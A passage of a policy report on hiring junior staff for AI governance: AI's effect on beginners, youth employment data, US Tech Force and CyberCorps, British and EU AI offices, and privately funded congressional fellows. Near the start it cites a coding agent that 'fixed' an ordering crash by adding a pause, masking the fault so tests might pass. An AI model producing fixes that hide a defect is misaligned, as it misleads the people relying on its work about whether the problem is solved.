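Even if beginners have been good value in the past, AI may change that, as economists who study apprenticeships have argued. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Microsoft executives Russinovich and Hanselman argue more specifically that coding agents give senior engineers an "AI boost" but impose an "AI drag" on beginners, who lack the judgement to direct the agents and check their work.

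In one example, a program crashed because its parts sometimes ran in the wrong order. An AI agent added a pause, which left the underlying fault in place. If the crash then stopped appearing in tests, a beginner might think the problem was solved, while an engineer who understood how the parts interacted would reject the fix. By contrast, seven engineers working part-time built a preview of a new Microsoft product in ten weeks, with AI writing 98 per cent of the more than 110,000 lines of code.

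These examples show how a drag could arise, but they don't measure one, because Russinovich and Hanselman don't compare beginners who used agents with beginners who didn't. Coding agents are also improving so quickly that examples of particular mistakes soon become outdated.

Even so, they want companies to keep hiring beginners and accept that this reduces output at first. They propose that trained senior engineers, called preceptors, each teach three to five beginners for at least a year. If a preceptor did nothing else, each beginner would take 0.2 to 0.33 of a senior engineer's year, close to the 0.3 assumed in the earlier illustration of supervision time.

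Payroll data suggest that many employers are doing the opposite. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers, rather than 110, for every 100 at the start).

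Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. The change came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computer occupations, so it isn't confined to software.

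Whether AI caused it is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, and the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for the 16 per cent relative decline reported in an earlier version of the study. The gap has kept widening since then, long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is harder to blame.

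Canadian evidence is less alarming. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They thought recent trends might reflect AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes, trade disputes with the United States or some combination of these. Statistics Canada has since found little evidence that AI is to blame for a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have been hiring less in general, regardless of exposure to AI.

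The American and Canadian results overlap more than the headlines suggest. The Business Data Lab (2026) reports that Statistics Canada also found stagnating employment among under-30s in occupations that involve a lot of coding. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while the rates of leaving or losing jobs stayed similar. That resembles the American pattern of reduced hiring. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how the studies define young workers. Statistics Canada's group is aged 15 to 29, so it includes teenagers working in shops as well as graduates looking for their first office job.

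None of these figures covers policy analysts separately, and the American ones are a particularly uncertain guide to government. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces this difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

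The summary's distinction between codified and tacit knowledge is useful for thinking about policy work. Employment fell among young people in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced people in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. A junior policy analyst's job usually involves both. AI can compare two drafts of a bill or explain a statute, but an analyst learns which objections an agency's lawyers will raise largely by sitting in meetings with them. If the American pattern carries over, offices will need juniors less for drafting and have more reason to take them to meetings.

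The "AI drag" could be worse in policy than in software. Programmers can run tests that catch some mistakes, but when a briefing attributes a power to the wrong agency, the mistake may go unnoticed until an official tries to use that power. But a newcomer who can ask an AI model how a committee works may need less of a senior colleague's time. An office could test which effect is larger by randomly choosing which junior analysts use AI for their first drafts and recording how long senior staff spend correcting each draft.

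## Government hiring drives in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Between October 2023 and October 2024 the US government hired about 250 people to work on AI. It had lost most of them by April 2025, and that December it started a new hiring programme meant to be four times as large. The public records of both drives are detailed enough to show where federal hiring stalls. Britain and the European Union have hired for work much closer to AI governance.

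### The AI Talent Surge

On 30 October 2023 President Biden told federal agencies to recruit people who understood AI, as part of a broader executive order on the technology. The administration called the recruitment drive the National AI Talent Surge. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which was in charge of it, reported the results of the first five months in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

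| Route | Career stage | Hired by end of March 2024 | Planned for April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' own hiring | Not stated | Over 150 | Not stated |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Senior | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | Early-career | 0 | 52 |
| US Digital Service | Senior | 1 | 7 |

Agencies reported their own figures, which count "AI and AI-enabling" roles, including lawyers, recruiters and programme managers as well as engineers. The Department of Defense, which is not in the table, planned over 9,000 such hires by the 2025 financial year, so the label evidently covered a wide range of jobs.

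In the two weeks after the order, the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received over 2,500 applications for AI-related roles, about 29 for each of the 86 AI-related fellows they expected to take in 2024.

Agencies could also hire faster. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave them direct-hire authority for several technical occupations, which let them skip the normal rating and ranking of candidates. Government Executive (2024) reported that the authority would last through 2028 unless OPM ended it sooner. But agencies used it for only about 30 per cent of their AI job announcements. A career fair seems to have worked better. The 32 agencies taking part offered about 100 posts to 4,500 prospective applicants and made more than 100 hires.

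The drive aimed to build the government's capacity to make and enforce AI policy (the sense of "AI governance" used here), to use AI in public services, and to support research. The task force's hiring figures don't separate recruits by aim, so they don't show how many worked on rules for AI developers.

By October 2024 the White House was reporting 250 hires, according to Lawfare, and agencies planned to add more than 500 by September 2025.

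### The dismissals of 2025

Federal recruits usually spend their first year on probation, when an agency can dismiss them fairly easily. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, OPM told agencies to dismiss nearly all probationary employees who had not yet gained civil service protection. OPM dismissed dozens of its own probationary staff on a group call. The order threatened most of the AI specialists who had joined in the previous year, although it wasn't aimed at them. Governments that want to shrink quickly tend to start with their newest staff, which puts everyone hired in a recent drive at risk.

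In April Time reported that most of the Talent Surge recruits had quickly been pushed out. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped to hire about 250 of them, told the magazine that only about 10 per cent remained, a figure The Independent repeated. That would be roughly 25 people. Her figure is an estimate, not a payroll count, but she was in a good position to make it.

In the earlier illustration of supervision, a recruit's output in the first year only just made up for the senior staff time lost. On those numbers, an employer that dismisses people after a year gets no return from training them. Retention in that illustration depended on whether recruits left for better pay or more interesting work, but here the employer ended the jobs.

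According to Fortune (2026), 386,826 people left the US federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026, most of them by resigning or retiring. About 122,000 joined, 55 per cent fewer than in 2024. Those who left included more than 16,500 people in information technology roles, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

These departures also matter to beginners, because some of the people who left could have trained them. A research group at the Internal Revenue Service told Congress's audit office that it had lost 63 employees in 2025 who worked at least partly on AI. The agency was using 126 AI applications and had no plan to fill its skills gaps, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*.

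In 2025 the administration also closed the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which for decades had brought graduates of many disciplines into federal agencies. Finalists had to find an agency to hire them, and in the programme's last ten years an average of half never did, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. Agencies paid OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which probably deterred some agencies, and finalists who faced a long wait may have taken other work.

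The programme's loss of half its finalists was an obvious fault. But it was also one of the four programmes in the study that found fellows more likely than finalists to be working in government years later. The study pooled the four, so it can't show how well this one worked, but the finding was a reason to try fixing the programme before closing it. The US Digital Corps still formally existed, but Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that by May 2026 it had not brought in a class since Trump's return.

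### Tech Force: from 1,000 planned to 500 at work

In December 2025, ten months after the dismissals began, OPM announced the US Tech Force, a programme to bring about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists into government for two years each. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist, often says too few young people work for the government. Only 7 per cent of federal employees are under 30.

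The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), a bulletin for its personnel offices, sets out the rules. Candidates first take a standard technical test, such as a coding assessment. Those who pass have their résumés reviewed and then go through pass-or-fail interviews, including technical ones. OPM puts the successful candidates on a shared list, known as a certificate, and agencies choose from it. The hiring agency makes the offer, does the paperwork, provides the work and pays the salary.

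Fellows join under Schedule A(r), a hiring authority for fellowships and exchanges that skips some steps of ordinary federal hiring. An appointment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it to four.

Kupor had hoped to fill the first cohort by the end of March 2026. It took much longer.

| Date in 2026 | Progress | Goal or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | Nobody at work yet | 1,000 hired, at the earliest |
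| Mid-April | Over 700 candidates offered to agencies | |
| Late May | About 200 hired, about 10 at work | Over 100 at work in June, 300 to 500 by the end of summer |
| June | About 60 at work | |
| 17 November | About 500 at work | 1,000 |

The November figure comes from Kupor, who told a conference that the programme was going "really well" (Alder, 2026, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). An OPM spokesperson said the programme would still reach its goal.

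Eleven months after the launch, hiring has reached half the target. That is about twice the number hired in the first year of the Talent Surge, but it replaces about 3 per cent of the information technology staff the government had lost.

The May figures are the most informative because they separate people hired from people at work. Ninety-five per cent of those hired had not started. Other candidates were still waiting to be hired. In a memo of 2 June, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that 911 Tech Force candidates had passed every test and were available immediately (431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts). He urged agencies to choose quickly, before the candidates lost interest. More applicants would only have increased the number of people waiting at both stages.

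### Why it took so long

Some of the delay came from confusion over the rules. Agencies normally have to give priority to laid-off federal employees who apply and qualify, and a great many laid-off employees were looking for work in 2026. The rule doesn't cover Tech Force, because of the hiring authority it uses, but Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that OPM had to explain this to agencies' personnel staff. Those staff also weren't used to choosing from a list someone else had drawn up.

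Central screening should save work, since a good engineer can take one test for twenty agencies. The Federation of American Scientists sees a lot of promise in it in its commentary *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. But the old Presidential Management Fellows Program also vetted people centrally and left agencies to hire them, and it lost half its finalists as a result. LawAI warned of this problem before the first Tech Force fellow started, and suggested that OPM match candidates to agencies, perhaps with a system like the one that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals.

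Onboarding, the period between an accepted offer and the first day of work, took longer still. Eric Sidle, the chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, said in May that he would hire 50 to 100 of the candidates if he could. His department had only just reached the background checks for those it had chosen. The Department of Energy's chief information officer made a similar complaint about onboarding in June.

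Security clearances explain part of the delay. LawAI estimates that ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days and a typical clearance takes two to six months or more, depending on the level. If the special hiring authority cut the first stage from 100 days to 40 and a clearance then took 120 days, the total wait would fall from 220 days to 160, still more than five months. LawAI recommends interim clearances, which let people start while the full investigation continues. Agencies use these unevenly, perhaps because officials overestimate the risk that a recruit will ultimately be denied clearance.

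Another complaint was about veterans' preference, which gives former members of the armed forces an advantage in federal hiring. In August Pete Waterman, who directs a federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the preference had made hiring through Tech Force difficult. His agency then temporarily put him on leave.

The selection rules suggest how this could happen. Commerce's bulletin applies veterans' preference after the interviews, which candidates either pass or fail. If ten people pass, the process doesn't rank the best engineer above the tenth best, so the preference can strongly influence whom an agency has to consider first. A manager who wants a particular specialist may have to consider someone else first. The rule is meant to repay military service. Waterman's complaint doesn't show how many posts it affected or for how long.

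Funding may be another cause. Congress gave Tech Force no dedicated money at its launch, so each agency had to pay salaries from its own budget. In his June memo, Kupor listed confirming funding and finding interview panelists among the barriers that agencies should remove.

At a conference in November 2026, Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, proposed judging an agency's hiring speed by whether it could hire an interested candidate within two months, MeriTalk reported. Few of the Tech Force candidates on agencies' lists in April can have started by June, when only about 60 people were at work.

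### Junior people at a senior grade

Tech Force appoints most of its fellows at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale. The US Digital Corps recruited similar people but started them five grades lower, at GS-9.

| | US Digital Corps | Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Usual starting grade | GS-9 | GS-14 |
| Pay | $86,000 in Washington | $150,000 to $200,000 |
| Length | Two years | Two years, extendable to four |
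| Afterwards | Permanent federal job | No right to a further job |
| Size | 70 fellows in the 2024 cohort | About 500 by November 2026 |

The candidates range from new graduates to people with a few years' experience, so only some are entry-level by the usual cut-off of two years. The first fellow to start at OPM had graduated the year before. An official who took fifteen years to reach GS-14 may have to teach a 23-year-old who starts on the same salary. Someone familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lack the experience and skills typical of that grade, and that nobody knew how their pay would affect their colleagues' morale.

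The high grade makes the offer more attractive, but Kupor told FedScoop at the launch that people who want to maximise their earnings are probably still better off in the private sector. The grade also leaves little room for promotion, a problem that participants in Georgetown's 2024 discussion described among senior technical recruits.

An agency could have hired two people from the Digital Corps for roughly the price of one Tech Force fellow, with the prospect of keeping both as they gained experience. Tech Force mostly provides two years of work now. OPM tells applicants that companies will value what they learn in government, and about 40 companies have joined as partners. Fellows who want to stay will have to compete for permanent posts like anyone else. To keep some of them at little cost, the government could adopt LawAI's suggestion to exempt them from open competition for up to three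 years after they finish, as it already does for Peace Corps volunteers.

The first fellows will finish in 2028, so it is too early to say how many will stay.

### Building systems or overseeing developers

Most Tech Force recruits build and repair the government's own systems. Kupor planned to use some at OPM to look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance, and Sidle wanted his recruits for modernisation projects. According to Gizmodo, others were to work on AI for drones and weapons. The Pentagon has since begun recruiting for its own branch of the programme, called "War Force". *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes this branch as also offering young recruits access to policymaking.

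An engineer who spends two years on a fraud detector will learn how to get data out of an old system and how an agency approves new software, but not necessarily how to judge whether a developer's safety report is sound or how much a failed hacking test proves about a model. LawAI noted at the launch that the list of planned projects didn't include evaluating advanced models. It argued that adding this work would attract better candidates, since few people can do it outside government. The rules would allow it, since Commerce's bulletin lists "governance frameworks" among the possible AI tasks.

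The fellows may also learn less about institutions than their title suggests, because many of them work in self-contained Tech Force teams. At the November conference, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that technologists need to work beside the people who understand a programme and those it serves.

For oversight, the larger obstacle is where the programme gets its senior staff. Tech Force borrows engineering managers from its partner companies and lets them keep shares they have earned but do not yet own. OPM names OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the partners. Federal law forbids officials to work on matters that directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of their outside employer. A manager on leave from OpenAI could probably rebuild a housing database but couldn't review OpenAI's safety report. An AI regulator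 that copied Tech Force could recruit junior staff this way but would have to find their supervisors elsewhere.

### A third of new hires

In the summer of 2026 the administration extended the idea of early-career hiring to the whole civil service. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026), a memo dated 30 July, set a target that at least 33 per cent of agencies' outside hires should be early-career in the financial year that began on 1 October. Agencies had to reserve posts and money for these recruits, and any agency that expected to miss the target had to explain why and how it would catch up. Nextgov/FCW reported the guidance in August in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing plans* (2026).

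The government hired about 122,000 people in the year to January 2026. A third of that would be roughly 40,000, many times the size of Tech Force, though the order behind the memo does not cover some security and law-enforcement posts.

The target is a share, so an agency can meet it without hiring more beginners. Suppose an agency usually hires 100 outsiders, 20 of them early-career. If it cuts experienced hires from 80 to 40 and still takes 20 beginners, their share rises from 20 to 33 per cent, but there are fewer experienced recruits who could help train them. Interns also count towards the target. Agencies are asked to forecast how many interns they will convert to regular staff, but the memo sets no government-wide target for conversions or retention.

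It also asks agencies to put new posts, including technical ones, outside the Washington area wherever they can, which would widen the pool of applicants. But the 911 Tech Force candidates available in June were all on lists for Washington-area posts.

It is uncertain whether enough young people want the jobs. In November Kupor and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, visited Texas Christian University to urge students to consider federal careers, a trip covered in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026). Quirarte predicted in 2025 that the firings would make technologists "really hard" to recruit.

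Other figures suggest the opposite. The NobleReach Foundation, a non-profit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first cohort, then 1,300 and 3,000 for the next two. However, its applicants are not representative of all students, and a supported fellowship differs from an ordinary post in an agency that has just dismissed its newest staff. Students may like the work but have doubts about the government as an employer. If so, a few years without mass dismissals will probably do more to change their minds than Kupor's speeches.

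### CyberCorps: training for jobs that disappeared

People trained on a CyberCorps scholarship can end up in debt when the government stops hiring them. Graduates have 18 months to start the public service they owe in return for their funding. If they don't complete it, any funding they don't repay becomes a federal student loan with interest counted from the day of the award, according to NSF, the science agency that runs the scheme.

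The arrangement worked while agencies were hiring. The scheme produced 5,341 graduates between 2001 and October 2025, and the National Security Agency alone employed 846 of them. The scheme's budget rose from about $63 million in the 2024 financial year to $72 million in 2025. But the cancellations that began in February 2025 affected students with offers from NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies, according to emails seen by Defense One's sister publication.

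The students had few alternatives. The scheme aims to place at least 70 per cent of them in the federal executive branch, which had stopped recruiting, and no more than 20 per cent with state, local and similar employers. Participants told CyberScoop that state and local jobs were just as scarce. A student who graduated in May 2025 had until November 2026 to find a post or face the debt.

During the government shutdown that autumn, OPM promised a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time, CyberScoop reported. NSF paused new enrolment, then lifted the pause in January 2026, so new students were joining while earlier ones were still looking for work.

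On 2 June 2026, Kupor's list of people ready to be hired included 549 from CyberCorps. An average of about 1,080 students a year held the CyberCorps scholarship between 2018 and 2025, about twice as many as were on the list. Some of the 549 may have had other offers or been close to starting work, but CyberScoop described a "growing backlog of unplaced graduates" in 2026.

The backlog is hard to reconcile with the 95.3 per cent placement rate in NSF's report, though much depends on which graduates the rate covers. Graduates have 18 months to find a post, so those still looking within that period haven't broken the agreement. If the rate leaves them out, it will stay high long after the jobs have gone. The university staff who run the scheme told CSET that it shouldn't be judged only by whether every recipient ends up in the federal government, and that they wanted shorter waits for security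 clearances. A count of graduates without a post six, 12 and 18 months after finishing would have shown the problem much sooner.

CyberCorps students had agreed to repay their scholarships if they did not work for the government after graduating, but no agency was obliged to hire them. An AI governance scholarship on the same model would need the government to promise to share this risk, for example by cancelling the debt of graduates who apply for enough suitable posts but are not hired.

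### The offices that test and regulate AI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, is the American body whose work is closest to that of the EU AI Office. It tests models and develops standards but has no power to fine anyone. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which in February 2025 faced a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was barely a year old, so it was unusually exposed to cuts aimed at first-year employees, who made up much of its staff. Lawfare cited a report that the cuts might "gut" the institute. It survived and was given its current name in June 2025.

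CAISI is part of Commerce, so it could in principle take Tech Force fellows at GS-14 if its managers defined suitable work for them. The fellows would earn up to about $200,000, slightly less than the bottom of the typical pay range on Hannay's job board.

Britain's AI Security Institute tries to compete with company salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. In 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the lowest level, the salary was £35,720 and the allowance at least £29,280. At the top, the salary was £68,770 and the allowance £76,230.

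The allowance lets the institute pay an engineer well without appointing her to a grade meant for people who run large teams. She can still be promoted, which avoids one of Tech Force's problems. But a policy adviser without the allowance may earn about half as much as an engineer at the same level, which is a problem in an office that depends on the two working together. £145,000 was worth roughly $190,000, so the institute still paid less than the companies whose models it tests.

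The British pay scale also has a clear junior level. The institute advertises mostly for researchers and engineers, but it has taken on people from fellowships such as ERA's and hosted projects for GovAI's. A new graduate who has spent a summer with a supervisor the institute trusts has a plausible way in. The public record of federal hiring since 2025 shows no similar route into CAISI.

The Commission wants 38 more posts for the EU AI Office, which would increase its staff of 145 by about a quarter, but the office has less freedom over pay than the British institute. When it began recruiting technology specialists in 2024, it offered them posts as contract agents, a type of temporary EU employee whose pay depends on grade, qualifications and years of experience. The Commission's pay rules do not allow it to keep raising a salary offer to compete with an AI company.

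Contract agents of this kind can generally stay at the Commission for no more than six years. An engineer who joined at 26 in 2024 would have to leave by 2030 unless she won a permanent post, usually through a competition open to many others. By then she would have seen the first investigations from beginning to end, so the office would badly want to keep her. The congressional research suggests that one long-serving employee can matter more than a team's average experience, so the six-year limit could harm the office more than is apparent from its headcount.

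These differences affect which of the two benefits each body can expect from hiring juniors. Tech Force offers high pay for a short stay, while the EU offers lower pay for a longer but still temporary one. Of the three, the British arrangement looks best suited to producing experienced technical staff, because it combines competitive pay with room for promotion. That is a judgement about its design, and testing it would require figures on how many of its early recruits are still there.

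### Did the recruits improve anything?

Hiring records show when people started work, but not whether the work improved. Tech Force could hire its target of a thousand people without changing any agency's decisions. The Talent Surge's own progress report credits its recruits with writing policy on the government's use of AI. This is a real contribution, but experienced officials might have written the same policy without them.

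The best evidence from any of these programmes comes from the US Digital Service's work on Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. After the pandemic, states resumed checking who was still eligible, and many people lost cover because of paperwork. The service and the federal Medicaid agency helped four states improve their systems. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, described by MeriTalk, compared these states with others and estimated that the help raised the share of renewals completed automatically by 21.6 percentage points and cut refusals on procedural grounds by 8.3 points.

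This is a large effect, and the other states provide a comparison that hiring figures lack. The result supports the view that a small number of technologists can improve government work quickly. But the Digital Service hired senior people, so the result doesn't show whether beginners could do the same. Renewing insurance also produces thousands of similar decisions that researchers can count, while a regulator may review only a handful of safety reports in a year.

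Researchers could use Tech Force to study younger recruits in a similar way, because fellows reached some agencies months before others. If agencies recorded how their projects were going before the fellows arrived, researchers could compare agencies that received fellows early with those still waiting. The comparison would be fairer if OPM had assigned fellows by lottery where several agencies wanted the same person, since the agencies that hire fastest are probably better run.

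## Who pays for fellows in government

Agencies pay Tech Force fellows out of their own budgets, but outside organisations pay many other technologists who work in Congress or federal agencies. These include Horizon's fellows and those whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) helps to place. This arrangement gives offices that can't afford an AI specialist one for free, but critics object that it lets private donors influence who advises lawmakers on AI.

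### How an outsider can pay for a fellow

Congress generally forbids the use of private money for official work. According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a House commission concluded in 1977 that no company or other outsider should pay for the House's business. The House makes an exception for fellowships that mainly serve the fellow's education and don't give special interests an undue advantage.

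Under this exception, an organisation independent of the office runs the programme, and a sponsor pays the fellow. The member of Congress can choose or approve the fellow but can't raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own office. The office directs the fellow's work and may not assign anything that benefits the sponsor, except through what the fellow learns. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company keeps paying a scientist while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The rules allow this as long as she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

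The manual defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career programme, so the exception suits experienced people better than new graduates, though students can come as interns. Paid fellows must follow the same rules of conduct as House staff, but they aren't House employees, and the House Ethics Committee acknowledges that it technically can't enforce House rules against them.

The Senate has stricter rules on fellows' funding. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows funded mainly by one company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. If a fellow stays more than four weeks, the supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much. Fellows who work for more than 60 days and earn at least $150,160 a year (the 2025 figure) must also disclose their own finances. Horizon's ordinary fellows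 earn less than that, and its senior fellows earn well over it.

It is unclear whether a donor's "interests" include its policy goals or only its financial interests. Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that wants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. If policy goals count, a fellow funded mainly by such a donor could hardly work on AI in the Senate. If only financial interests count, the rule does not cover the kind of influence that most worries Horizon's critics.

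Agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to them as it does to other officials. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) cites the same Act as the basis for fellowships in Congress, but the ethics committees of both chambers rely on their own rules.

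### What Politico reported

In October 2023, while the Senate was considering how to regulate AI, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary of the findings, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied mainly on three senators for AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for licensing AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

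From these facts about funding and placements, Politico inferred that the fellows were tied to a network steering Washington towards AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this focus would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies.

Lazzaro went too far in calling the influence covert. Horizon had announced that summer that its fellows were starting work in agencies and congressional offices, and the Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced the post. Open Philanthropy also named fellows and their hosts on its website. One of those fellows supported the Senate AI Caucus and worked for Senator Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three.

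That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were supporting AAAS and so indirectly paying people in Congress who worked on AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Politico inferred that the money gave the companies influence over regulation. The companies had an obvious motive to seek influence, since new rules could cost them a great deal, but the payments don't prove that any fellow favoured them. AAAS continued its AI cohort in 2024, when its members included a neuroscientist from UC Santa Cruz.

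Open Philanthropy had links to AI companies too. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held a stake in Anthropic. He transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

### How the programmes replied

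Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy had spent almost $3 million on the 2022 fellows, but he described the relationship as "really hands-off". He added that some people who had worked at big AI companies were quite critical of them.

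The director of AAAS's fellowships gave a similar assurance several years before its AI cohort, saying that sponsors couldn't dictate what fellows did. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who worked on AI in the Biden White House under the 1970 Act, said he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

The programmes' best practical argument is that Congress has too few experts of its own. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes aides who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that offices without technical knowledge rely on briefings from AI companies. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million. An office that turned away an outside-funded fellow might therefore depend more on industry.

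### Have fellows changed any laws?

The clearest AI example concerns computer chip exports. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The act would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, export controls are popular in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

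But the article has no evidence that the fellow worked on the bill, and Banks's office didn't respond when asked. National security hawks also favour export controls, so Banks could easily have introduced the bill without the fellow. Similarly, a Horizon fellow's published profile says that she supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but this doesn't show that she influenced the committee, because a committee that already wanted the controls would have given her the same work.

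Older fellowships are better documented. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed 2,014 Senate forms for *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. There was no form for Robert Bartolo, a fellow whom the engineers' association IEEE-USA sponsored to work for Senator Bob Casey in 2014–15. Bartolo said he worked with a committee to put parts of Casey's clean-vehicle bill into a highway bill. The clean-vehicle bill closely resembled IEEE-USA's published recommendations, and POGO thought Bartolo seemed to have broken the Senate's conflict-of-interest rules.

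Bartolo had applied partly because he was worried about climate change, so he might well have done the same work whoever paid him. His case shows that a fellow can help shape legislation his sponsor wants, but not that the sponsor's money changed his advice or Casey's position. A sponsor's motives are clearer in a report by a fellow from Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, who wrote that the laboratory benefited from having an employee who could turn the political landscape "into opportunities for the lab".

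A better test is possible because most Horizon fellows receive more than one offer. Researchers could compare the offices that got a fellow with those whose offers were turned down. They could count each office's AI bills, amendments and letters before and after the placement, and sort them by whether they addressed long-term risks or current harms. Fellows may prefer offices that already agree with them, so the change in each office would matter more than the final totals. Kao and Ji's finding that staff affect how many bills an office produces makes it plausible that fellows have some effect, but it doesn't show whether they would shift an office's work toward long-term risks or current harms.

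### Influence without instructions

Donors can get their views represented in government without telling fellows what to say if recruitment favours people who already agree with the donors. Suppose 30 per cent of qualified technologists think catastrophic risk should be Congress's main concern about AI, and these people are three times as likely as the others to hear about a fellowship and apply. They would make up 56 per cent of applicants. Even if the programme chose fellows without regard to their opinions, about 20 of 35 would hold this view, compared with 10 or 11 if everyone had been equally likely to apply.

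Hosts can choose among fellows, which reduces this effect but can't remove it. A senator who dislikes one fellow's views can make an offer to another, but only from among those the programme has selected. Programme staff may also act on what they think a large donor would like, even if the donor never asks.

There is good evidence that funders influence which subjects fellows work on. In 2023 most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and only one worked on space. Open Philanthropy classified its grant under two of its priorities, biosecurity and potential risks from advanced AI. An office that gets a biosecurity specialist for free will probably spend more time on biosecurity, whatever the specialist's views.

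The evidence on fellows' opinions is weaker. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and by the Washington Examiner's count it had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. That balance is a poor measure of fellows' opinions, because people in both parties can share a view on AI risk. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published criticisms of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon could settle much of this by running an anonymous survey on AI policy of applicants, fellows and technologists who never applied, and publishing each group's answers.

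### How few donors there are

Grantable, a database of American tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. One source dominated in each year.

| Year | Recorded grants | Largest source | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.6 million | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 98% |
| 2023 | $12.0 million | Good Ventures | 99% |
| 2024 | $11.5 million | National Philanthropic Trust | 65% |

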